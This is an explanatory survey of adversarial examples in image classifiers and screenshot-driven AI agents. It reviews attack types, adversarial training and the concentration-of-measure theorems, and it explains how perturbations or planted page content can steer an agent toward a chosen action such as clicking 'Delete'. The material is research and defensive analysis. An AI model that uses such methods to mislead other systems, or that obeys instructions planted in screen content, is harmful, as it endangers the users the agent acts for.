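# Are adversarial examples unavoidable for AI agents with high-dimensional sensory input?

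## What an adversarial example is, and what "unavoidable" can mean

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, which label what a picture shows. For example, a classifier labels a photograph "panda", but after someone changes the pixel values by amounts too small to notice, it labels the photograph as some other animal. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the subject with the panda example, more than a decade after the discovery of adversarial examples.

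The same weakness now matters outside classification. Some AI agents operate computers from screenshots, and some robots move based on camera images, so misreading an image can cause a wrong click or movement. Several theorems imply that adversarial examples must exist when inputs have very many dimensions, as images do. Researchers disagree about whether those theorems apply to real images and to the systems people build.

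The US standards agency, NIST (2025), traces the idea back to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. In 2013, two groups independently worked out how to use the model's own mathematics to search for the damaging change. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper posted online in 2017, got malicious PDF files past malware detectors. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, worked on images and coined the name. They found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, a network still got about half right. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

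### Counting dimensions and measuring changes

A computer stores each pixel of a colour picture as three numbers, for red, green and blue. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. A 32 by 32 picture is a list of 3,072 numbers. A 224 by 224 picture, a common input size for photo classifiers, has 150,528, and a full-HD screenshot (1,920 by 1,080) has about 6.2 million. This count is the input's ambient dimension, because each picture is a single point in a space with that many axes. Higham (2023) points out in *Can We Rely on AI?* that real pictures may occupy only a thin part of that space. Their intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which they vary, could be far lower.

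There are three common measures of how "slight" a change is. The ℓ2 size is the straight-line distance between the two points, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ0 size is the number of values that change, regardless of how much each one changes. The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen measure.

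ℓ2 size is awkward for comparing pictures of different resolutions, because it adds up over all the values. The mean squared error (MSE) corrects for this by dividing the squared ℓ2 size by the number of values, so that MSE = ε²/n for a change of ℓ2 size ε in an image of n values. The square root of the MSE is then the typical change per value. An ℓ2 change of 5, spread evenly, works out as follows.

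| Image | Values (n) | MSE | Typical change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.0081 | 23 grey levels |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.00017 | 3.3 grey levels |
| 1,920 × 1,080 | 6,220,800 | 0.000004 | 0.5 grey level |

In the smallest picture this is heavy, visible grain. In the screenshot it is less than the smallest step the file format can record, so an attacker would have to change only about a quarter of the values, by one level each. The attacker could also use the same ℓ2 budget to turn eight pixels from black to white, because ℓ2 size measures the total change but not where in the image it occurs.

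The conversion matters for any claim that high dimension makes adversarial examples "smaller". With a fixed ℓ2 budget, the change becomes harder to see as resolution rises, whereas with a fixed MSE, the ℓ2 budget grows with the square root of n. The conversion also matters when comparing published figures. Szegedy and colleagues needed a typical change per value of about 0.0065 (1.7 grey levels) on photographs and about 0.06 (15 grey levels) on small handwritten digits. The pictures and the networks also differed, so the gap alone is weak evidence about the effect of dimension. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) reports typical MSEs between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, or typical changes of about 2.5 to 0.25 grey levels.

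### Three formal definitions

The informal definition hides a choice. Write x for the original input, x′ for the changed one, f for the classifier and c for the true label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature by what it compares f(x′) with:

- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The output differs from what it was before.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The changed input falls where the classifier is wrong.
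- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The output differs from the original's true label.

All three definitions agree if the classifier labeled the original correctly and the alteration is too small to change the correct label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that both conditions nearly hold for accurate classifiers and small alterations, so the choice of definition seldom matters in practice.

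The second condition is less reliable for screenshots. Eight dark pixels in a row make a minus sign, and a minus sign in front of a bank balance changes the correct reading of the screen. A model that reads the new sign correctly would count as defeated under the "prediction change" and "corrupted instance" definitions, but not under "error region". It has not erred by the informal definition above either, because the right answer changed.

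The definitions can also give very different results in theory. Suppose an input is a row of on–off switches set at random. The true label is "yes" when two particular switches are on, but the classifier outputs "yes" only when fifty are on. The formulas of Diochnos and colleagues show that changing the classifier's output takes 25 flips on average, so it seems robust, but reaching an input it gets wrong takes at most three. They prefer the error-region definition for this reason. But as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes, researchers usually lack true labels for the changed inputs, so experiments use one of the other two definitions.

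The choice of definition also determines which classifiers a theorem covers. A perfect classifier has no error region, so theorems that define adversarial examples by the error region apply only to classifiers that already make some mistakes. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) instead compares the classifier's output on the altered input with the original input's class, and its result extends to classifiers that make no mistakes on unaltered inputs.

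### Attacks and the standard defence

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model completely, including its internal parameters, and can compute whether to raise or lower each input value to make an error more likely. This is the worst case for the defender, and most tests assume it.

Many attackers have only black-box access, which means they can submit inputs and see the outputs but can't inspect the model. Even so, NIST reports that recent methods often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples against a different model, without querying the target, and then tries them on the target. Biggio and colleagues already simulated an attacker who collects similar data and trains a substitute model. Transfer success varies widely. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, examples made for one classifier caused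 error rates from 2% to 87% in others.

In a patch attack, the change doesn't have to be hard to see. The attacker can alter one small region in any way, but nothing outside it. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) printed a sticker they had designed without knowing the scene and laid it on a table next to a banana. A classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. A patch covering 5% of a 224 by 224 picture can have an ℓ2 size of up to 87, so a proof that a defence withstands ℓ2 changes of up to 5 doesn't cover a change that large.

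The standard defence is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples against the model as it trains and teaches it the correct answers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) describes the first version as impractical because each step required a slow search. Faster ways of finding adversarial examples removed much of that obstacle. NIST still lists the method among the most promising defences, but warns that it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

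Studies report the result as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. If a model gets 90% of clean images right and the attack succeeds on a third of those, its robust accuracy is 60%. A stronger attack discovered later may lower that figure. A certificate is a proof that the output stays the same for every change within the budget, so no later attack within that budget can overturn it.

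### Models that act on what they see

Unlike a classifier, which outputs one label and stops, an agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for letting its Claude models operate a desktop, describes this loop. The user states a task. The model requests a screenshot, and a program returns one. The model then chooses an action, such as a left click at given coordinates or a string to type. The program carries it out and sends back the result, usually with a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting actions. The model can also request several actions in a row before it gets a new image. Robots that run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements, also observe, choose and act in a loop.

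In this setting, outsiders supply much of the input, since whoever writes a web page controls part of the screenshot. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) treats screen content as untrusted for this reason, and mentions manipulated images along with hidden text. A legible instruction planted on a page is a different kind of attack, since the model may read it correctly and go wrong by obeying it. The system also shrinks images above a size limit, which was 3.75 megapixels, or about 11 million values, for Claude Opus 4.7, so a pixel-level change to a larger image must still work after the shrinking.

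"Wrong" is also harder to define. A click that lands three pixels off but still hits the intended button is not an error, while a click on "Delete" may be a disaster. Each action also affects the next screenshot, so a mistake can carry forward, or the model can notice it in the next screenshot in time to recover. Theorems and experiments about single labelled images leave this out.

### Four readings of "unavoidable"

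People who call adversarial examples unavoidable may mean any of four things:

1. No classifier, however built, could avoid them on this kind of data.
2. Networks trained the way people train them now do not avoid them.
3. Avoiding them is possible but costs too much, in data, computing power or lost accuracy.
4. A real attacker, with limited knowledge, time and access, can find them and use them.

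*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) gives a similar list of explanations: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. All four concern the defender, not the attacker.

A theorem about one of these readings does not generally settle another. The exception is that if no accurate classifier can avoid adversarial examples within some perturbation budget, then today's networks cannot either, and no amount of money will help. But the failure of today's networks, or the high cost of fixing them, does not show that every accurate classifier must fail. Proving that adversarial examples exist also does not show that anyone can find them.

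The claim that every classifier has adversarial examples should be limited to accurate classifiers, because one that outputs "cat" for everything never changes its prediction and so is, in one sense, perfectly robust. Shafahi and colleagues therefore prove that, under their assumptions, a random input is very likely either misclassified or close to a misclassified input. Their proof rests on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set that fills half the space. Such a theorem covers any function from pictures to labels, including human vision. Bubeck and colleagues take human vision as evidence against unavoidability in this sense, because people seem to classify images robustly and with few errors. The point is fair but weaker than it looks, because nobody can run a white-box attack on a person, and Diochnos and colleagues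 cite work on images that may mislead people who have little time to look.

A toy problem shows that today's networks can fail even where a robust classifier exists. One class consists of points on a sphere around the origin, the other of points on a larger sphere with the same centre. Bubeck and colleagues recount that Gilmer and co-workers trained state-of-the-art networks on this task and found adversarial examples for most points. Yet a rule that measures distance from the centre separates the classes robustly, so the adversarial examples were avoidable on this data.

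A robust classifier can exist but take too much computation to find. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task in which an ordinary accurate classifier is easy to learn and a modest number of examples is enough to identify a robust one. But any algorithm of a very broad type, which includes most known learning methods, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the dimension to find the robust classifier. The task is artificial, so the result proves that this can happen but leaves open whether it happens with images.

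Adversarial examples can exist but be too hard for a realistic attacker to find. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) construct such a case in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*. They start from a classifier that has adversarial examples and attach a short digital signature to every input. A new classifier checks the signature first and rejects the input if it does not match. Adversarial examples still exist, because every changed input has some valid signature, and an attacker with unlimited computing power could find it by trying them all. An attacker with realistic computing power would have to break the cryptography. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) also holds that adversarial examples are not an issue if they are too hard to compute. Garg and colleagues leave open whether anything similar can work for practical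 problems such as image classification, where natural images do not come with signatures.

Real attackers may not use any of this mathematics. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, not by running an optimisation. A guarantee against changes of a grey level or two would not have prevented these attacks.

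## Theorems that apply to every classifier

A theorem about every possible classifier has to be based on where the points of each class lie in the input space and how far apart points in that space are, rather than on how any particular classifier works. The theorems behind the first reading of "unavoidable" all do this using concentration of measure. They differ mainly in their assumptions about the data, and most of the dispute about them is over those assumptions.

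### A half sphere and its surroundings

Extending the Earth's northern hemisphere southwards by a tenth of the Earth's radius, about 640 km, gives a region that covers 55% of the globe. Mathematicians call this region the ε-expansion of the hemisphere, meaning all points within distance ε of it. Here ε is 0.1, counting the radius as 1.

In three dimensions the expansion gains little. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, expanding a half sphere by the same 0.1 leaves out fewer than one point in seven million. The general bound, which Shafahi and colleagues take from earlier work in geometry, is

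share covered ≥ 1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n. A point's height above the equator is one of those coordinates, so in 3,072 dimensions it is typically about 0.018. Nearly the whole surface therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, and a step of 0.1 is more than enough to cross it.

A classifier's regions may not be half spheres, so the theorems also need the isoperimetric inequality, which is the result that the half sphere has the smallest ε-expansion of all sets that cover half of the sphere, including sets made of many scattered pieces. So no region that covers half of the sphere can stay far from most points.

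### The proof on the sphere

Suppose that every input lies on the sphere and that a classifier divides the sphere into regions, one per label. Let c be a class whose region covers at most half of the sphere, which is true of every class except possibly one. Let V be the ratio of the peak density of class c's points to the density they would have if spread evenly over the whole sphere. The proof by Shafahi and colleagues has four steps.

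1. Let R be the region that the classifier labels c. Everything outside R covers at least half of the sphere.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the ε-expansion of that outside area covers at least as much as the expansion of a half sphere. It therefore misses at most a share δ = √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).
3. Call a point of class c safe if the classifier labels it correctly and no change of size ε or less alters the label. A safe point must lie inside R and more than ε away from everything outside R, so all safe points lie in the leftover share δ.
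4. The class can put at most V times as much probability into any area as an even spread would. A random point of class c is therefore safe with probability at most Vδ.

So with probability at least 1 − Vδ, either the classifier misclassifies the point or the point has an adversarial example within ε. If the class is spread evenly over a tenth of the sphere, V is 10. Then at n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, at most about one point in 750,000 is classified correctly and has no adversarial example within ε.

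No step of the proof depends on the classifier's design. The result even covers a classifier that can answer "don't know", because the inputs it rejects count as part of the area outside R. Against such a classifier, though, the attacker may only be able to make it answer "don't know".

### The theorem for images

Real images don't lie on a sphere. With values from 0 to 1, they lie in a cube with sides of length 1 and n dimensions. Let U be the peak density of class c in this cube, where an even spread has density 1. For ℓ2 changes, a random point of class c is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε with probability at least

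1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

again provided that the classifier gives label c to at most half of the cube.

The four steps are the same, but the geometric argument is less direct because no single shape has the smallest expansion in a cube. Shafahi and colleagues start from points whose coordinates follow a bell curve. In that space, the shape with the smallest expansion is a half space, which is everything on one side of a flat cut. They then apply the bell curve's cumulative function to each coordinate, which spreads the values evenly between 0 and 1. That function has a slope of at most 1/√(2π), so the conversion shrinks every distance by a factor of at least 2.5.

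The paper gives the exponent as −2πε², which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct to −πε². The error comes from the last line of the proof, which bounds the tail of exp(−t²) instead of the bell curve's exp(−t²/2).

For U = 1 and ε = 1, the corrected formula guarantees that at least 99.3% of points are misclassified or have an adversarial example, compared with 99.97% under the printed formula. On a 224 by 224 image, an ℓ2 change of 1, spread evenly, shifts each value by about 0.66 grey levels, too little for anyone to notice.

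That example is too favorable to the theorem. A class with U = 1 fills the entire cube evenly, so its images are random noise. Since the classifier gives label c to at most half of the cube, it gets at least half of these images wrong even without an attack. A fairer example has two classes, each filling half of the cube evenly, so that U = 2. A perfect classifier exists for these classes, and the theorem still guarantees that at least 98.6% of each class lies within a distance of 1 of an image with the other label.

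In one such problem, the "bright" class contains all images whose average value is above 0.5, and the "dark" class contains the rest. The average of n independent random values has a standard deviation of only 0.29/√n. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 can lower every value by 1/√n, which moves the average by 3.5 standard deviations and turns all but about one in 1,900 bright images dark.

But in this problem the darkened image really is dark, so the right answer has changed and the image isn't an adversarial example by the ordinary definition. The theorem counts it anyway because it applies to every function from images to labels, including the true labelling, which is a perfect classifier. If U is small and the true labelling gives class c at most half of the cube, then most points lie close to a point whose right answer is different. It follows that wherever small changes don't change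 the right answer, as people assume is the case for photographs, U must be very large.

The effect of dimension depends on U as well. In terms of mean squared error γ, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues write the bound as

1 − U · exp(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ)).

With U and γ fixed, this bound approaches 1 as n grows. For changes of 0.66 grey levels per value on a full-HD screenshot, it guarantees something for any U up to about 10⁵⁸. But U can also grow exponentially with n. A class whose images use only the darker half of each value's range has a U of at least 2ⁿ, so the bound guarantees nothing for changes smaller than about 120 grey levels per value. Volumes estimated by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that real image classes are packed at least that tightly.

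### Many small changes, or a few large ones

For ℓ∞ changes the theorem has the same formula, with ε now the largest change to any one value. The theorem is weak here because a change of 1 can turn black into white at every pixel, so only values of ε far below 1 are interesting, and for those the formula usually gives a negative lower bound on the share of vulnerable points. For example, with U = 1 and a change of eight grey levels (ε = 0.031), the lower bound is −400%.

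Shafahi and colleagues conclude that their bound is close to the best possible, because some sets in the cube have small ℓ∞ expansions. For example, a classifier could look up one fixed pixel value and answer according to whether it is above 0.5. Changing every value by up to eight grey levels would flip the answer only for images in which that value was already within 0.031 of the threshold.

The ℓ∞ bound is stronger for a class that occupies a small part of the cube, as at least one class must when there are many. Suppose a class is spread evenly over a thousandth of the cube's volume, and the classifier assigns its label to exactly that region. By the tighter version of the theorem, an ℓ∞ change of eight grey levels can then change the classifier's label for at least 23% of the class's points.

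For ℓ0 changes, where the attacker may change up to k values by any amount, the corresponding probability is at least 1 − 2U · exp(−k²/n). With U = 1, this bound reaches 99% at k = 893, which is 0.6% of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image. For a full-HD screenshot, the required k is about 5,700, or 0.09% of the values. The percentage falls as n grows because the required k grows only with the square root of n. The theorem doesn't cover patch attacks, because the values that must change could lie anywhere in the image.

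### Theorems that start from the classifier's mistakes

Another group of theorems avoids the problem of the right answer changing. They start with the inputs the classifier already gets wrong and show that most other inputs are close to one of them.

The clearest case is a toy problem with two concentric spheres. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses an inner sphere of radius 1 and an outer one of radius 1.3, with points spread evenly over each. If a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong, its errors are farthest from the other points on average when they all lie in a cap around one pole. But in high dimensions, even a cap that holds 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, and most points lie near the equator. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where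 n is the number of dimensions, p is the accuracy on the inner sphere, and Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a value must be to exceed a share p of a bell curve.

In 500 dimensions, if a classifier has a 1% error rate, the average distance from an input to the nearest error is about 0.10. Reducing the error rate ten-thousandfold, to one in a million, only about doubles that distance, to 0.21.

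Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs and found that the distance to the nearest error was always close to this limit, the best possible for the error rate. One network made no errors on 20 million random test points, yet an attack that stayed on the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

A classifier can avoid adversarial examples by making no errors at all. A network with a simpler design suited to the task, trained on unlimited data, learned a boundary that provably separates the spheres, so it had no adversarial examples on them. The same design trained on only a million points also passed a test on 20 million random points, so an ordinary accuracy test could not have distinguished the two networks. But the second network's boundary was wrong in most directions, and it had adversarial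 examples.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, generalise the argument to any space in which measure concentrates. Define α(b) as the largest share of the space that can lie more than b away from a set that fills at least half of it. Suppose the classifier's error rate is higher than α(b₁). If at least half of all points were more than b₁ from every error, the errors could make up at most α(b₁) of the space, which is a contradiction. So more than half of all points lie within b₁ of an error. Because these points fill more than half the space, all but at most α(b₂) of the space lies within b₂ of them, and therefore within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

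Spheres, cubes and bell-curve distributions all qualify. So does any input whose n values are independent of each other, however each one is distributed, if the size of a change is the number of values it alters (ℓ0). For a 224 by 224 image made of independent values and a classifier with a 1% error rate, changing 1,178 values is enough to reach an error from 99% of inputs. If the error rate is one in a million, changing 1,666 is enough. These numbers apply to images of random noise, not to photographs, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph depend strongly on each other.

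Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, replaces the shape of the space with a condition on each class, called Talagrand's transport inequality. Think of the class as a pile of sand. Reshaping it into another pile means moving the grains, and W₂ is the root-mean-square distance that they travel in the cheapest rearrangement. The inequality requires that

W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ√(2 · KL(ν‖μ))

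for the class distribution μ and every other distribution ν. KL is relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and σ is what Dohmatob calls the natural noise level of the class.

To apply this to adversarial examples, let ν be the class distribution restricted to the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The relative entropy is then ln(1/e), where e is the error rate on that class. So the whole class distribution can be moved onto the classifier's mistakes over a typical distance of no more than σ√(2 ln(1/e)), which is 3.0σ for an error rate of 1% and 5.3σ for one in a million. Dohmatob proves that beyond this distance, robust accuracy falls at least as fast as the tail of a bell curve.

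If a class consists of one picture plus independent noise of size σ on every value, the noise in a 224 by 224 color image has an ℓ2 size of about 388σ, so a change of ℓ2 size 3σ is less than 1% of the noise already in the class. When that change is spread evenly over all n values, the change to each value shrinks as 1/√n. The inequality holds for Gaussian distributions, uniform distributions on spheres, and any distribution that a smooth mapping produces from one of these.

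### Images from a smooth generator

Many image generators turn a list of d random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve, into a picture. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that real images come from such a generator and that it is smooth, meaning that changing the list by a distance t changes the picture by at most L·t. By the bell-curve isoperimetric inequality, applied to the lists, if no label covers more than half of the images, then at least 83% of images lie within a distance of 2L of one with a different label, whichever classifier is used.

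If the generator roughly preserves distances, L is about 1 and a typical image has a length of about √d, where d is the images' intrinsic dimension. The change is then 20% of the image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. This percentage depends on d, not on the number of pixels.

Unlike the others, this theorem also guarantees that the generator could have produced the changed picture. It extends to pairs of classifiers too. If two classifiers disagree on at most 5% of images, and no label is too common, at least 73% of images have a single change of size 2L that alters both outputs. This may explain why transfer attacks work, although it only shows that a shared change exists.

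The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that the generator is smooth. A smooth generator that makes both cats and dogs must also make everything in between, so some pictures always fall near the border between the two classes. Fawzi and colleagues note that the theorem would not apply if each class had a separate generator. They also conclude that if human vision withstands small changes, natural images can't come from a generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional.

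Applied to CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, using a trained generator with d = 100, the bound implies that a change of at most 10% of the typical image length is enough to fool any classifier on a quarter of images. Much smaller changes fooled actual networks. For a quarter of images, a change of 0.02% was enough to fool a standard network, and 0.2% was enough to fool one with adversarial training. The bound is 500 and 50 times as large as these changes, so even if the theorem's assumptions hold, most of the weakness of those networks has some other cause.

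| Result | Assumption about the data | Does the classifier have to make errors? | Change that is enough for most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Each class has a limited peak density in the cube | No | ℓ2 size of about 1 if the peak density is low |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Points spread evenly over concentric spheres | Yes | About Φ⁻¹(accuracy)/√n on a sphere of radius 1 |
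| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any space where measure concentrates, such as inputs with independent values | Yes | About √n changed values, for independent values |
| Dohmatob | Each class satisfies the transport inequality | Yes | About σ√(2 ln(1/error rate)) |
| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth generator makes the images from d random numbers | No | 2L |

### Forcing a chosen answer

The theorems so far concern attacks that succeed if they cause any wrong answer. An attacker who wants an agent to click "Delete" needs one particular output, and the inputs that produce it may make up only a tiny part of the input space.

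Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the cube theorem to this case. Suppose that every label's region fills at least a share V₀ of the cube. A region that small isn't yet close to everything, but expanding it by

ε₀ = √(ln(1/V₀)/π)

makes it fill at least half of the cube. From there the usual argument takes over, and a further expansion by ε reaches nearly every point. So aiming for a chosen label costs at most ε₀ more than settling for any wrong one.

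This extra distance doesn't depend on n, and for 1,000 labels with equal shares it is 1.48. A budget of one grey level per value has an ℓ2 size of 1.52 on a 224 by 224 image, so the extra distance nearly doubles it. On a full-HD screenshot the budget is 9.8, and the extra distance adds only 15%. As n grows, the extra distance needed to choose the answer falls to zero relative to this budget.

ε₀ also rises very slowly with the number of labels. A full-HD screen has about two million positions to click. If each were a label with an equal share of the cube, ε₀ would be just 2.15.

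Equal shares are a strong assumption, though. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that a fixed minimum V₀ is reasonable because the average share is one divided by the number of labels, but a single region can still be far smaller than the average. Most of the cube is noise, so a classifier could assign nearly all of it to one default label and keep the others for inputs that look like pictures. If a region's share shrinks exponentially with n, ε₀ grows with √n and the extra perturbation no longer vanishes. The theorem also needs a bounded U, like the one it extends.

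### Why random noise doesn't find them

Random noise rarely causes errors, as Szegedy and colleagues showed with noisy images of digits. We would expect it to cause them often if nearly every image is so close to an error.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, explain it with a point at distance ε from a flat decision boundary. The attacker moves straight towards the boundary. Random noise goes in a random direction, and in n dimensions only about 1/√n of its length points towards the boundary. If the noise comes from a ball of radius r around the point, the probability that it crosses is at most

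½(1 − ε²/r²)^(n/2).

For a 32 by 32 colour image and noise up to ten times as large as the adversarial change, that is about one in ten million.

A classifier can be accurate and resistant to random noise but still be vulnerable to small adversarial changes. Sutton and colleagues prove this for two classes that fill overlapping balls of radius 1, with a flat boundary halfway between the centres. When the centres are 0.1 apart in 10,000 dimensions and each class is spread evenly through its ball, the classifier errs on fewer than two points in a million. All but about two in a million points have an adversarial example within a distance of 0.1, yet random noise drawn from a ball of radius 0.1 causes an error at most about three times in 100,000.

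Their experiments show the same pattern, though less cleanly. They trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found small adversarial changes for a median of 90% of test images across the pairs. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each of those images, with ℓ2 sizes up to a set multiple of the adversarial change. When the limit was twice the adversarial size, 0.17% of the images were misclassified at least once. This rose to 2.6% at five times the size and 41% at ten times. For two standard networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the attack worked on 94% and 97% of images, while noise ten times as large caused errors on only 2.5% and 1.4% of those.

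The 41% is far above the flat-boundary formula's limit of about one image in 5,000 after 2,000 tries. Either the real boundaries curve around the images or the attack missed smaller changes that cause errors. The formula explains why noise is a poor way to look for adversarial examples, but it doesn't accurately predict how often noise finds them.

The effect also depends on a gap between typical points and the boundary. When Sutton and colleagues changed the setting so that this gap shrank towards zero as the dimension grew, random noise did cause errors at a steady rate. So passing a noise test shows that a classifier's boundary isn't right next to the data, but it doesn't show that the classifier can withstand an attacker.

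### Existence and search

The theorems in the table, and the one about chosen answers, prove that adversarial examples exist, but not that an attacker can find one. The isoperimetric inequality guarantees that some nearby point has another label, but the proof doesn't show which direction to move in, and the noise results show that guessing a direction almost never works.

Proving that adversarial examples exist doesn't prove that an attacker can find them, which takes a separate argument. In the two-ball model of Sutton and colleagues, an attacker who can compute the gradient of the output with respect to the input immediately gets the best direction in which to change the input, but the classifier in that model is linear.

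Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, prove a much broader result for inputs whose values are independent. They give an algorithm that, for any classifier whose error rate isn't vanishingly small, finds an error from almost every starting point in time polynomial in the dimension. The number of values it changes is within a constant factor of the existence theorem's bound. The algorithm goes through the values one by one and estimates, by sampling, how much each possible change would raise the chance of ending in an error. It needs only random samples of the data and a way to check whether a given input is an error.

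Etesami and colleagues prove that any efficient search of this kind must test inputs far from the original, even though the input it finds is close to it. Their algorithm doesn't break the digital-signature defence of Garg and colleagues, because the algorithm needs the input's values to be independent and a signature depends on the rest of the input.

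## Do real images meet the theorems' assumptions?

Higham points out that if a theorem proves adversarial examples inevitable, they can be avoided only when one of its assumptions fails. For the cube theorem, the assumption most likely to fail is that U, the peak density of a class, stays moderate as the dimension grows. Shafahi and colleagues themselves give an example in which it fails.

### The same digits with more pixels

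MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 grey pixels (784 values). Replacing every pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels multiplies the number of dimensions by b² but adds no information. Shafahi and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the fundamental limit if the allowed ℓ2 perturbation also grows by a factor of b. Every possible classifier has adversarial examples of size ε for a share p of the original digits if and only if every possible classifier has them at size bε for the same share of the enlarged digits.

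This is true because any classifier for one size can be adapted to the other. A classifier for small digits can handle large ones by first averaging each block into a single value. Averaging shrinks distances by a factor of at least b, so an attacker who needs a change of ε on the small digit needs at least bε on the large one. A classifier for large digits can handle small ones by enlarging them first, which stretches distances by exactly b. A change of bε on the large digit has the same MSE as a change of ε on the small one, because the squared size of the change and the number of values both grow by a factor of b².

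The enlarged digits occupy zero volume in the larger cube because the pixels within each block are always identical. Their peak density is therefore infinite, and the cube theorem gives no guarantee about them, even though the best possible classifier is exactly as vulnerable as before. So the lack of a guarantee isn't evidence of robustness.

Shafahi and colleagues then trained networks on digits that were 28, 56 and 112 pixels wide. With ordinary training, the networks became much easier to fool as the images grew. With adversarial training, each doubling of the width doubled the ℓ2 change that the networks could withstand, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier. The ordinary networks' extra weakness on large digits therefore came from their training, and is evidence for the second reading of "unavoidable" but not the first.

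Dimension doesn't explain the difference between data sets either. A 56 by 56 image of a digit has 3,136 values and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072, and both data sets have ten classes. Yet the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that photographs vary in more ways than digits do, which would make their classes more spread out and lower U. They inferred this from how strongly neighbouring pixels are correlated and didn't measure U itself.

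### What a robust classifier needs

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, instead ask what must be true of the data if a robust classifier exists. They scale all inputs to fit in a ball of radius 1. Their three-step argument assumes that some classifier misclassifies at most a fraction δ of inputs when an attacker can change each input by up to ε in ℓ2 distance.

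1. At least one class has a share of at least 1 − δ of its points safe from attack. Let S be the set of these safe points and R the region that the classifier gives that label.
2. Every point within ε of a safe point must also lie in R, so R contains the ε-expansion of S.
3. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a basic result on the volumes of expanded sets, then gives Vol(S) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ · Vol(R), which is at most e^(−nε) · Vol(R).

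So nearly all of that class must lie in a region of exponentially small volume. Such a class is called localised. In 3,072 dimensions, a class can withstand changes of 1% of the ball's radius only if nearly all of it fits into at most one 20-trillionth of R's volume.

This condition is milder than it sounds. In 3,072 dimensions, shrinking any shape by 1% in every direction also reduces its volume to about one 25-trillionth of the original. The condition mainly rules out classes that fill their regions almost to the edge, as evenly spread classes do.

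Localisation doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because all the classes could be packed into the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Suppose that each class has a small set that holds all but a share δ of its points, and that at most a share γ of its points lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier errs on at most δ + γ of inputs under attack. It gives each class's label to everything within ε of that class's set, after removing the overlaps. With δ = 1% and γ = 2%, its robust accuracy is at least 97%.

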